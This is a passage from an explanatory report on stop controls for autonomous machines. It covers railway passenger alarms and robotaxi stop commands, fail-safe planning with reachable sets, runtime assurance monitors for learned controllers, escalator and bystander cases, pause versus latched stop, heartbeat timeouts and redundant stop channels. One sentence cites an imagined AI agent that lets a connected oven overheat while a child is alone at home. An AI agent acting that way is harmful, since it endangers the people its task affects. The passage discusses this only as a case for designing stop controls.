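Railways avoid much of this difficulty because they automate little of the judgement. Door signals and a distance counter or timer are enough to establish that a train has left a platform, and a person decides the rest. Railway practice is strong evidence that one stop control can safely have two effects, but weaker evidence that a machine can choose among five effects.

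### Compromises

The easiest compromise is to have only a few responses, which is already normal practice. European passenger alarms have two automatic responses, and Boston Dynamics' Spot has two levels of stop. A designer can often use one response for several situations if it is acceptable in all of them, even if it isn't the best in each. The unmanned truck has a single halt mode because it stays on the hard shoulder, where stopping is nearly always safe.

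A machine can also slow down while someone decides whether to stop it. CEN's 2014 standard allows this as an option for fast trains. If a passenger pulls the handle at more than 200 km/h, the train may slow down automatically, but not below 160 km/h. A robotaxi could also start slowing as soon as it received a stop command. This would shorten the distance it needed to stop later and show the passenger that it was responding, but on a motorway it would also make the car slower than the traffic behind it.

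A fixed maximum delay prevents endless postponement. Suppose the car's hazard rate is 0.0002 per second and the next lay-by always seems to be 60 seconds away. Each time the car applies the rule, the chance of a serious injury is 0.017 if it drives on and 0.02 if it stops in the lane, so it continues. After ten minutes, the accumulated chance is more than 0.11. A deadline that starts with the command and never resets would make the car stop sooner. Designers can estimate the deadline by dividing the benefit of the better stopping place by the worst plausible hazard rate. With a benefit of 0.015 and a rate of 0.0005 per second, the deadline is 30 seconds.

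Existing rules mostly limit the time for a decision, not the time until the stop. A European train driver must respond to the alarm within about ten seconds, but the alarm rule doesn't limit how long the driver can keep going after acknowledging it. APTA doesn't limit the whole delay either, though it requires an event recorder to log both the request and any override. For vehicles, a deadline for the stop itself is therefore still mainly a proposal. Such a deadline would also have to depend on the location. A burning train in a long tunnel might need ten minutes to reach a station, and a 30-second deadline would stop it in the smoke before it got there.

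Visible acknowledgement is compulsory on European trains. Under CEN's standard, a light at the handle must start flashing within a second of the pull, along with a sound. When the driver acknowledges the alarm, the light turns steady, the sound stops, and the driver can open a voice link to the passenger. APTA asks only for an indication that the request was sent. The difference matters in a smoke-filled carriage like the one at Holland Park. In a car, the screen could also show where the car will stop and how many seconds that will take.

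The last compromise is a second press that forces an immediate stop. The first press would start the context-sensitive response, and the second would mean that the person had seen that response and still wanted the car to stop at once. Such a control might have helped the passengers near Heidelberg. But on European trains now, once the driver has acknowledged one alarm, the system automatically acknowledges any others, so further pulls don't force a stop. This is sensible in a burning tunnel, where dozens of frightened people may pull the handles without knowing that the exit is a minute away.

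For cars, the second press therefore remains a proposal, and it would need protection against panic. People often press a button repeatedly when nothing seems to happen, so the car should count a second press only after it has visibly acknowledged the first. A separate covered switch would be safer still. The European rail specification similarly requires at least two successive actions to operate an emergency handle that can open a door at any speed. In a moving car, the second press should bring the car to a halt as quickly as it can while still steering, rather than cut all power.

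## How can a safe way to stop be kept available at every moment?

The rule for choosing the least harmful stop works only if an acceptable stop still exists when the command arrives. Suppose a driverless car comes over the brow of a hill at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a lorry is standing 40 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes at once at 6 m/s², it needs 52 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 12 m/s. A better stop button wouldn't help, because the car approached the hill too fast and already had no safe way to stop when the lorry came into view.

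A system that people can stop at any time has to avoid situations with no safe way out, even when nobody wants to stop it. In fail-safe planning, the system keeps a checked escape route ready while it works and takes no action that would leave it without one.

### Safe now and safe later

The method needs three definitions. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. For a car, the state is mainly its position and speed, and the main rule is that it must not be hitting anything. The terminal set contains the states the system can remain in, such as standing in a lay-by. The backup policy is the behaviour that takes the system to the terminal set, such as braking at 6 m/s² while staying in the lane.

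A system can be in the safe set and still be bound to fail, like the car at the brow of the hill, which hadn't yet touched the lorry. Zheng and colleagues call the states from which no action can prevent a failure the "inevitable failure set", and point out that a system that detects a problem only after entering this set can't be saved. Designers therefore look for a smaller region inside the safe set, called a control-invariant set. From every state in this region, at least one available action keeps the system in the region.

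*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) treats a full stop in town as a safe end state while the car keeps to its own lane, but not while it is merging into or crossing other traffic. Before the car enters a junction, it needs a plan either to stop short of it or to clear it.

Some machines have no reachable terminal set. For example, a patient at home whose heart pump might not restart has no safe way to stop it, and better planning software couldn't create one.

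### One step at a time

A fail-safe planner repeats the same check several times a second:

1. The system starts with a verified path to the terminal set.
2. It proposes an action for the next step, such as holding its speed for half a second.
3. It works out where that action would leave it, and checks whether the backup policy could take it safely from there to the terminal set.
4. If so, it takes the action and stores the new path.
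5. If not, it tries more cautious actions. If none of them passes, it follows the path that it verified one step earlier.

Whichever branch it takes, the system finishes the step with a verified path. Since it also starts with one, it has one after every step, by induction. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) states the two assumptions behind this proof: the vehicle must start with a safe path, and its estimate of where other road users could go must include every possibility.

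The car therefore still has the earlier path if the planner runs out of time or finds no acceptable action. A stop command can use the same path, so it has to wait for at most one planning step.

The method also sets a speed limit. Suppose a car plans every half second, can brake at 6 m/s² and can see 50 metres of clear road. If it holds its speed *v* for one more step and then brakes, it travels 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres. The highest speed at which it can always stop is the solution of

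0.5*v* + *v*²/12 = 50

Multiplying by 12 gives *v*² + 6*v* − 600 = 0, so *v* = −3 + √609, which is about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h).

Now suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a crest 50 metres ahead hides the road beyond it.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Clear road in view (m) | Road needed to hold speed for one more step, then stop (m) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50.0 | 43.3 | Hold speed |
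| 0.5 | 20 | 40.0 | 43.3 | Brake |
| 1.0 | 17 | 30.8 | 32.6 | Brake |
| 1.5 | 14 | 23.0 | 23.3 | Brake |
| 2.0 | 11 | 16.8 | 15.6 | Hold speed |

At half a second, holding speed fails the check, so the car starts braking along the path it verified at the start. That path needs only 33.3 of the 40 metres left. The car can't detect whether anything is behind the crest. If more road comes into view, it can speed up again.

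The same reasoning applies to a drone's battery. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s through the air, has 900 seconds of battery and must land with at least 60 seconds left. If a 5 m/s wind is behind it on the way out, its ground speed is 15 m/s going out but only 5 m/s coming back. The return takes three times as long as the outward flight, so the drone must turn round after 210 seconds, with more than three-quarters of its battery left. If it waited until half charge, it would turn round four minutes too late.

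### Where other road users could be

The speed calculation assumed that nothing would enter the clear road. Planners relax that assumption by using reachable sets. The reachable set of another road user at a given time contains every place that person or vehicle could be.

For example, Nyberg and colleagues assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Under these limits, a car ahead travelling at 10 m/s could stop after 6.25 metres, or it could be 26 metres further on after two seconds and 43.5 metres after three. The range of its possible positions is therefore about 20 metres long after two seconds and about 37 metres long after three. A fail-safe path must avoid all of these positions, so a path that takes longer to finish has to avoid a much larger area.

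Hidden road users are harder because their speed and position are both unknown. Nyberg and colleagues describe three collisions that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator. In San Francisco, a Waymo hit a car hidden by a bus in October 2023, and another hit a cyclist hidden by a lorry in February 2024. In Phoenix, in April 2024, a Waymo collided with a vehicle that was turning left across its path and had been hidden by a stopped SUV. Waymo reported only minor injuries and assigned no blame.

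Orzechowski and colleagues deal with this by placing an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the car's view from which traffic with right of way could emerge. The imaginary vehicle may have any speed from a standstill to 10 percent above the speed limit. The planner then calculates that vehicle's reachable set as it would for a real one.

This can lower the safe speed a good deal. On a single-track lane, a hidden car may be coming the other way, and its driver also needs room to stop. If each vehicle gets half of the 50 metres, the highest safe speed drops from 21.7 to about 14.6 m/s.

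### Tests of fail-safe planners

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated three junctions. In one, a car approached a T-junction at 9 m/s to merge onto a larger road. A container hid traffic from one side until the car was about two metres from the lane it was joining. A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept going for 2.1 seconds, detected another car and braked at its maximum rate, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted in time. When the planner also considered the imaginary vehicles, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. On an empty road, it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to merge.

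The fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² was chosen as a compromise. At that rate, the car stops from 9 m/s in 2.25 seconds, during which a hidden car at 15.4 m/s (10 percent above that road's limit) travels about 35 metres. Braking half as hard would take 4.5 seconds, and the hidden car could travel 69 metres. A gentler emergency stop would therefore force the car to drive more cautiously the rest of the time.

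Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of a planner on a simulated road with a crest. The car started at 14 m/s, could brake at 5 m/s², and replanned every 0.2 seconds. As it approached the crest, its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. At 14 m/s it would need about 22 metres to stop, so it had to slow down.

The first version ignored hidden traffic and couldn't stop in time for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. The second had a separate safety filter, which did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard. The car stopped just in time if there was a vehicle, but it braked equally hard if the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third version took the filter into account when choosing its speed, so it slowed down earlier and could stop for the hidden vehicle without the filter intervening.

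The second and third versions were both able to stop, so the test mainly provides evidence about comfort and unnecessary braking. It used a single lane and perfect detection of everything in view.

A planner that assumes the worst of every visible driver would be slow in dense traffic. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore had their planner learn the reachable sets, meaning everywhere the nearby cars could be, during the drive. It starts by assuming that a nearby driver will barely accelerate, brake or swerve, and widens this range whenever the driver does something outside it. The planner also prepares an efficient path and a path that avoids the reachable sets. The two paths are the same for the first 0.4 seconds.

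The main test used recorded motorway traffic. A car began to change lanes, paused, and then cut in abruptly as the automated car approached at 20 m/s. The researchers tested eleven starting gaps three times each, for 33 runs per planner.

| Planner | Runs ending in a collision | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single prediction, same design otherwise | 27% | 19.9 |
| Assumes other cars hold their speed | 18% | 20.2 |
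| Worst-case reachable sets | 0% | 15.8 |
| Learned reachable sets, single path | 0% | 14.3 |
| Learned reachable sets, two paths | 0% | 19.3 |

The two-path planner was about 23 percent faster than the worst-case one and had no collisions, but it passed within 1.48 metres of the nearest car, compared with 6.53 metres for the worst-case planner. In a later test with two 1:10-scale vehicles, the one running the two-path planner safely overtook the other, which the team had modified to drive erratically.

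Even if the 33 runs were independent, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9 percent, and all the runs were variations on one manoeuvre. The guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within the learned range. A driver who has been steady for a minute and then swerves is outside that range until the planner has observed the swerve. Yang and colleagues note that the planner can start from worst-case assumptions instead, but this would presumably give up much of the gain in speed.

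### Runtime assurance

These planners check safety as part of planning. Runtime assurance puts the check outside the controller, so it can also supervise a controller that nobody knows how to verify, such as a large neural network. Aviation regulators have suggested runtime assurance for learned components for this reason.

A runtime assurance system has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a monitor that measures how close the system is to being unable to stop safely, a switching condition, and a simple fallback. In the car example, the monitor could calculate the spare stopping distance, which is the length of clear road in view minus the distance needed to stop. The complex controller drives while there are at least 5 metres to spare, and otherwise the fallback brakes. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not the neural network in the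 complex controller.

Switching is abrupt, so some designs adjust the controller's commands instead. Zheng and colleagues describe filters that select the permitted command closest to the controller's original one. A typical rule limits how much of the remaining margin the system may use in each step. If the limit is a fifth, a spare distance of 10 metres can fall to 8 in the first step and 6.4 in the second, but it never reaches zero.

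Zheng and colleagues draw a distinction that matters for stop commands, between supervisors that keep a system safe while it finishes its task and supervisors that end the task safely. The first kind only has to keep the system in the control-invariant set. The second must bring the system to a minimal risk condition within a finite time, hold it there, and keep it safe at every moment on the way.

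A supervisor may be able to keep a system within safe limits but not bring it to a safe stop. In one example from the review, a drone loses its radio link, and onboard software adjusts the pilot's last commands just enough to keep the drone inside a permitted area. The software doesn't land the drone, so a stop button would need a supervisor that can end the flight.

Researchers have tried this kind of supervision on learned controllers. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2019 demonstration in which a supervisor could override a learning controller on a small aircraft when sudden wind made the aircraft behave differently from its model. In more recent work, supervisors use reachable sets to block unsafe actions by learned driving software. These demonstrations show that the method can work with a learned controller, but not how often it would fail in service.

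A 2025 study of racing cars, also cited in the review, warns that a filter that corrects every mistake may prevent the controller from learning to avoid them. Engineers should therefore count how often the filter intervenes, because a controller that needs correcting every ten minutes is poor even if the system never crashes.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) built a supervisor with several fallbacks. Each driving behaviour, such as changing lanes, must supply an intended path and a fail-safe path. If the fail-safe path overlaps anywhere another vehicle could be, the supervisor rejects the behaviour and tries the next one. If no behaviour passes, the car continues its last manoeuvre, then tries the stored fail-safe path, and finally makes an emergency stop.

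In a simulated test, the researchers deliberately made the lane-change behaviour too optimistic. Without the supervisor, the car started to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided with a faster vehicle at 5.3 seconds. With the supervisor, the car stayed in its lane, slowed down and let the other vehicle pass.

The emergency stop at the end of the list is the only action that needs no approval. Spieker and colleagues want it to be simple and to work without knowledge of the surroundings, because the car may use it when the assumptions behind the other paths are wrong. A context-sensitive design therefore still includes a simple stop, as European trains do when the alarm system is switched off.

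If a supervisor issues a stop command because the planner seems faulty, the path that the planner stored may be faulty too. It would be safer for a separate component to check and store each path, and to carry it out without further input from the planner.

### Operating only where a stop is possible

Fail-safe planning prevents a car from entering the next few metres unless it has a way to stop. The same principle can determine which roads the car may use. Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, apply it to vehicles that a person drives or guides from a distance.

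In their example, a car reaches roadworks its automated system can't handle. A remote operator takes over, but the connection fails halfway through the roadworks. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is outside its operational design domain (ODD), so nobody has shown that it can stop the car properly there. The car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind.

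Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee safety, because the car's manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. A second network helps but doesn't remove the problem. They propose limiting remote driving to places where a dedicated onboard system could still make a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection.

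Requiring a dedicated system to stop the car is more realistic than requiring a perfect connection, because the system only has to bring the car to rest, not get it through the roadworks. It still has to take account of the car's surroundings. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard, requires enough self-driving ability on board to stop safely when the link fails, and warns that simply braking straight ahead is often risky.

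A simpler approach is to keep a corridor in front of the car clear, so that it can brake blindly if the link fails. With half a second to notice the loss and braking at 4 m/s², the corridor has to be 12 metres long at 8 m/s and 31.5 metres long at 14 m/s. The method therefore suits slow driving best, and it protects only what is in front of the car.

Operating limits can change during a journey. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and colleagues in which a car with a damaged sensor may continue under tighter restrictions. If the damage cut the car's view from 50 metres to 25, the stopping formula would reduce its top speed from 21.7 to 14.6 m/s. That may be too slow to be safe on a motorway, and the car should leave the road.

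These limits exclude some of the places where remote help is most useful. If the dedicated system can't stop the car safely within roadworks, the car has to wait in front of them or take another route. A fleet of waiting cars could block the street.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The induction proves that a safe path always exists if its assumptions are true, but snow can break them. Suppose the car in the first example is travelling at 21.7 m/s with 50 metres of clear road, but it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 6. It needs 89 metres to stop, so it reaches the end of the clear stretch at about 15 m/s. Zheng and colleagues warn that a monitor gives no protection against a hazard such as ice if neither the monitor nor the controller has a model of that hazard. If the car detects the snow, it can use the lower braking rate in the formula, which gives a speed limit of about 15.9 m/s.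 The designer can also make the car assume poor grip whenever the road's grip is uncertain.

Other people may break the rules that the planner expects them to follow. If it assumes that nobody drives more than 10 percent above the speed limit, it doesn't account for a driver who is going much faster. Orzechowski and colleagues justify such limits partly on the grounds that the automated car wouldn't be at fault for the behaviour they exclude. That may be a reasonable way to decide who pays for a crash, but passengers can be hurt regardless of who is at fault.

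By the same reasoning, they also ignore traffic approaching from behind in the car's own lane, because the following driver normally bears the blame. Nyberg and colleagues assume that all other vehicles are ahead. This is a serious omission for a stop control, because a path can pass either check and still cause a rear-end collision, like the hard stop in the motorway example with a 30-metre gap. A planner could include the following car's reachable set, but it might then find no safe path when that car is tailgating. It would have to leave more room in front so that its own car could brake more gently.

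Faulty sensors are a more basic problem, because the check relies on them. The simulations of hidden traffic used perfect detection of everything in view, but Cruise's car in San Francisco failed to recognise a pedestrian whose legs were visible to one of its cameras. Zheng and colleagues add that many designs depend on the system noticing a sensor fault at once. Real sensors often drift gradually, so the system may start the fallback late or switch in and out of it.

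As a partial remedy, Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edge of the visible area as if it were hidden. For example, if the car counts 45 of its 50 metres as clear, its top speed falls only from 21.7 to 20.4 m/s. But a margin at the edge won't help if the car fails to detect someone 20 metres away. The review also describes a "Blind Safe Stop" that researchers tested in 2020, using only wheel-speed and steering sensors. It can stop the car when all other sensors have failed, but it can't avoid anything in the car's path.

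A fallback is also much less useful if it can fail together with the main controller. In an invented example, the main controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails to work one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 10 million hours. If one in a hundred of the main controller's failures instead comes from a power supply that they share, both fail about once in 900,000 hours, eleven times as often. Making the fallback ten times more reliable would barely change this figure.

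Giving a backup system its own power, sensors and software reduces the risk that it fails along with the main system. Spieker and colleagues distinguish between a duplicate of the same behaviour and a fallback that works differently. A duplicate may succeed on a second attempt if the method involves chance, but it contains the same bugs. Separation adds expense and weight, and Zheng and colleagues note that the logic that transfers control between redundant systems can also fail. Formal proofs about that logic don't establish whether a real vehicle can carry out the emergency stop at high speed.

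Finally, requiring a guaranteed way to stop safely can make a system too cautious to be useful. In a crowd, a robot that allows for everything people might do may judge every movement unsafe, which researchers call the "frozen robot problem". At all three junctions that Orzechowski and colleagues simulated, the car switched to its fail-safe path even when no other vehicle was there. Excessive caution is also partly a safety problem, because unnecessary braking can hurt passengers and surprise the driver behind.

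Better planning removes some of this caution without weakening the guarantee. The car can slow down before the monitor has to intervene, as in the crest simulation. It can also remember what it has seen. In one junction simulation, a passing vehicle hid a lane that had been partly visible a moment earlier, and the planner assumed that traffic could be anywhere in the hidden area. A car that remembered the lane could have ruled out some of those positions and driven on sooner. More fallbacks also help, because a car that can steer onto the shoulder as well as brake can stop safely in more situations.

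Some of the caution is justified, however. At another junction, a house hid the road to the right, and the simulated car had to slow down a great deal before it could cross. The real junction, in the Bavarian town of Fürstenfeldbruck, has traffic lights, which the researchers left out of their model.

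## Who can order a stop, and how is the control kept working and protected from misuse?

Even a car that always keeps a safe way to stop needs somebody to order the stop. The person who notices the danger may have no control within reach, the command may not reach the car, or somebody may send it as a prank or an attack.

### Who notices and who can act

| Who | What they can see | How soon they can act | What they could get wrong |
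|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Smoke, illness or odd driving | Seconds | Stopping without checking the traffic behind |
| Bystander | Someone trapped or about to be hit | Seconds, if there is a control nearby | Doing nothing, or pressing for fun |
| Operator on the spot | The machine, its displays and its surroundings | Seconds | Misreading the alarms |
| Remote staff | What the cameras and sensors send | Seconds on a quiet day, many minutes on a bad one | Trusting a picture that is missing something |
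| Maker | Faults that recur across many machines | Minutes to days | Waiting too long because stopping costs it money |
| Emergency services | The scene, but not the machine's internal state | Minutes | Cutting power that was keeping something safe, as at Lac-Mégantic |
| Regulator | Reports from many places | Days or weeks | Acting late, or stopping too much |

Even the operator on the spot, who seems the obvious person to order a stop, can misunderstand a machine they work with every day. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms sounded during a release of toxic gas. According to Perez, the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and four workers died. In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner felt heavy vibration, shut down the healthy engine by mistake and noticed the vibration ease. The damaged engine failed as they approached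 East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died in the crash. A stop control should therefore show people what they have stopped, so that they can check it against what they meant to stop.

The person who sees the danger may also lack the authority to act. US federal rules leave the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators. Other employees can refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't shut down the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Perez also imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account but could turn off an ordinary oven with its knob.

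Regulators can see patterns that nobody at the scene can see, but they take longer to act. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, so the stop depended on whether an aircraft was already flying. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

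A company can't carry out a regulator's order more precisely than its controls allow. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A city that wanted to halt robotaxis near one burning building would have a similar problem if the robotaxi operator could stop only its whole fleet.

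One sensible approach is to base how many machines a person can stop on how much that person can see. A passenger or bystander would stop one machine, remote staff would stop the machines they supervise, and only the maker or a regulator would stop a fleet. Fewer people should be able to restart a machine than to stop it, because someone may still be in its way. Medical devices need a different rule, since a patient may not survive a long wait for someone authorized to restart the device.

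### The death at Davis station

Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, died after an escalator caught him at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, on 27 February 2026. He fell shortly before five in the morning, and his shirt tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the stop button, and McCluskey had no pulse by the time a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

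Accounts of the call for help differ. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, a passer-by phoned the emergency number after about 18 minutes, which brought the transit staff. According to Infobae, nobody had yet contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. Either way, pressing the button would have been much faster than phoning for help.

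The video can't show why people didn't press the stop button. Some were using the staircase beside the escalator and may not have looked closely. Others may have thought the man was drunk, or not known they were allowed to stop the escalator. The two who pulled at him had evidently seen that he needed help, so they more likely didn't think of the button.

Another reason may be that people see others staying calm and take this as a sign that nothing is wrong. In Latané and Darley's (1968) *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, people filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. But people don't usually ignore each other's trouble, and a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying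 still at the foot of an escalator. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and she fell. This time another rider pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026), and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The rider's position, rather than the campaign, may explain why someone pressed the button. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), that rider had been just ahead of the woman. The rider was close to the button and may have seen or heard the fall, whereas most of the people who passed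 McCluskey came along later.

Making a stop button conspicuous can lead to more misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. On the railways, the British operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Fines deter some people, but operators often can't tell who pressed a public button. That is a reason to keep the button visible and make the stop gentle enough that a prank does little harm.

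Even trained people with clear instructions hesitate to order a stop. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away if the approach isn't stable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Pilots do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. The landing usually ends safely anyway, and abandoning it takes extra time and fuel and may feel like admitting a mistake.

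### Interruptions that cost less

People might interrupt a machine sooner if doing so were less disruptive. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an emergency stop can lose so much work and make restarting so slow that people let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial workaround. He proposes a third option, intervenability, in which a person interrupts or adjusts the system for a limited time while it stays active in the background, and it then resumes.

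His simplest example is a car that is parking itself when a group of small children approaches. The driver pauses it until they have passed. In another, a truck's automatic braking reacts to cars joining the motorway, so some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the braking for a set time, then restored it and told the driver, would prevent the forgetting. (If drivers press it at every slip road, Herrmann adds, somebody should fix the braking system.)

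A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs *C*, failing to make a necessary one costs *L*, and the person thinks there is a chance *p* that stopping is necessary. Stopping is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If an unnecessary stop costs a factory €2,000 and a missed one costs €18,000, a worker who considers only these costs should wait to stop the system until the chance of trouble reaches 10 percent. If the worker can pause it for only €20, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. A cheap pause therefore lets people act on a vague suspicion, which is often all they have while there is still time to intervene.

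Herrmann wants these interruptions to be quick to start, quick to end and possible to undo. Everyone affected should be able to tell when one begins and ends, and the system should record it so that people can discuss it later. He also points out that many employees will dare to reject an AI's decision only if their employer backs them. The design of the button can't protect a worker whose supervisor complains about every lost minute.

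Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they demand, from a simple pause to adjusting several connected processes at once. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, but did not test them. He acknowledges that the idea is hard to test because nobody has built a complete intervention interface, and that laboratory studies are difficult because the situations it is meant for are rare and unpredictable. The claim that people avoid stops with serious drawbacks is plausible, and the pilots' behaviour fits it. But pressing the button at Davis station would have had almost no drawbacks for the passers-by. Reducing the drawbacks of a stop helps people who are deciding whether to press, but does little for those who haven't thought of it.

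Undoing a stop also has limits for machines that move. A robot can resume a paused task, but resuming doesn't reverse a collision that the pause caused.

### Priority, latching and reset

An interruption that ends by itself conflicts with the usual rules for an emergency stop. Poretschkin and colleagues want a stop function to take priority over all other functions and to stay active until someone deliberately resets it. These requirements are easy to apply to a machine that stops by losing power, but harder to apply to a driverless car that responds to a stop command by driving to a lay-by.

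The car still has to avoid cyclists while it stops, so the designer has to include collision avoidance in the stop function and give the whole function priority over the passenger's destination, the remote assistant's suggestions and the main AI controller. Adding collision avoidance makes the stop function larger. If the function comes to depend on the neural network that normally steers the car, its priority over that network gives little protection, which is another reason to use a separate, simpler fallback.

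Latching, which keeps a stop command active until it is reset, matters more in a context-sensitive design than in a simple one, because the machine keeps assessing the situation after the command. If a warning light goes out on the way to the lay-by, the car mustn't cancel the stop and rejoin the traffic. The standstill should be latched too, because Cruise's car had stopped with a pedestrian underneath it and moved off a twentieth of a second later.

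The car should still be able to change its response as things get worse. A workable rule is that it may switch from heading for the lay-by to braking in its lane, but not back. The exception is a car that has stopped on a level crossing, where a latched stop would keep it in the path of a train. Someone who can see the tracks and the space under the car must be able to release it.

In a deliberate reset, a person first clears the stop and then gives a separate command to start the machine. Releasing the button alone doesn't restart it. Insulin pumps that resume delivery automatically after a low-glucose suspension don't meet this requirement, so it is better to treat such a suspension as part of the therapy than as an emergency stop.

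Herrmann's pause also breaks the rule, because the system may resume when a timer runs out. A machine can have both controls if people can't confuse them. Someone who thinks a paused robot arm has stopped may reach into it just as the timer expires. The pause should look and feel different from the stop, show how much time is left, and never let the machine resume if it detects someone within reach.

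### When the signal disappears

A simple wired stop button often has a current running through its circuit whenever the machine is allowed to operate. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit and stops the machine. Wireless controls imitate this by sending a regular message, often called a heartbeat, perhaps ten times a second. The machine restarts a timer whenever a message arrives, and if the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the machine takes a default action.

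Railways used the same principle before radio. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a warning detonator had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

The length of the timeout is a compromise between avoiding unnecessary stops and limiting how far the vehicle travels after losing its connection. Suppose a remotely driven car loses its connection 20 times a day, and the gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of half a second. The chance that a gap outlasts a timeout of *t* seconds is then e^(−*t*/0.5). At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres for each second of delay.

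| Timeout (s) | Unnecessary stops | Distance travelled before the car reacts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 7 a day | 7 |
| 1 | About 3 a day | 14 |
| 2 | About 1 every 3 days | 28 |
| 5 | About 1 every 3 years | 70 |

The shortest timeout would make the car stop repeatedly in traffic for no reason, which would tempt its operator to disable the check, but the longest could let the car travel 70 metres through a town with nobody driving. The choice is harder for a fleet, because a thousand cars with a two-second timeout would make about 370 unnecessary stops a day.

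A staged response eases the conflict. The car could start to slow gently after half a second and stop only after two. It would then slow briefly about seven times a day, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous than stopping seven times. Real dropouts cluster in tunnels and between tall buildings, so an operator should measure them on the route before choosing the timeout.

The right default when a connection is lost depends on what the connection was for. A remotely driven car has lost its driver and must stop. A self-driving car that was only supervised remotely can first look for a good place to stop, and a drone may circle or fly home. A ventilator that loses contact with the nurses' station should keep ventilating and sound its own alarm.

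The heartbeat also has to come from the program that reads the stop button. If a separate communications chip sends it, the messages can continue after that program has frozen, and the machine will keep running even though the button no longer works. Each message should include a changing number or a timestamp so that the machine can reject old messages. The person holding the control needs a warning when the connection fails, because a wireless button that is out of range feels the same as one that works.

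### One channel, two or three

A stop channel can fail by missing a real stop command or by stopping the machine when nobody asked. Adding channels makes one or both of these failures less likely, depending on how many channels must agree to stop the machine.

Suppose each channel misses one stop command in 100, causes 0.1 spurious stops a year, and takes eight hours to repair after a false signal. First assume that the channels fail independently.

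- With one channel, the machine misses 0.01 of its stop commands and stops spuriously once in ten years.
- If either of two channels can stop the machine ("one-of-two"), both must fail for it to miss a command, so the probability is 0.01² = 0.0001. But each can cause a spurious stop, so these double to 0.2 a year.
- If both of two channels must agree ("two-of-two"), one failure is enough to miss a command, and the probability is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. A spurious stop needs a second false signal within eight hours of the first, which happens about once in 55,000 years.
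- If any two of three channels must agree ("two-of-three"), the probability of missing a command is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298. Spurious stops occur about once in 18,000 years.

The last two intervals are not credible because stop channels, like a main controller and its fallback, can fail together, for example when one technician installs them all wrongly. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. The table uses 5 percent.

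| Arrangement | Missed commands, independent | Missed commands, 5% shared | Spurious stops a year, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |
| One-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.195 |
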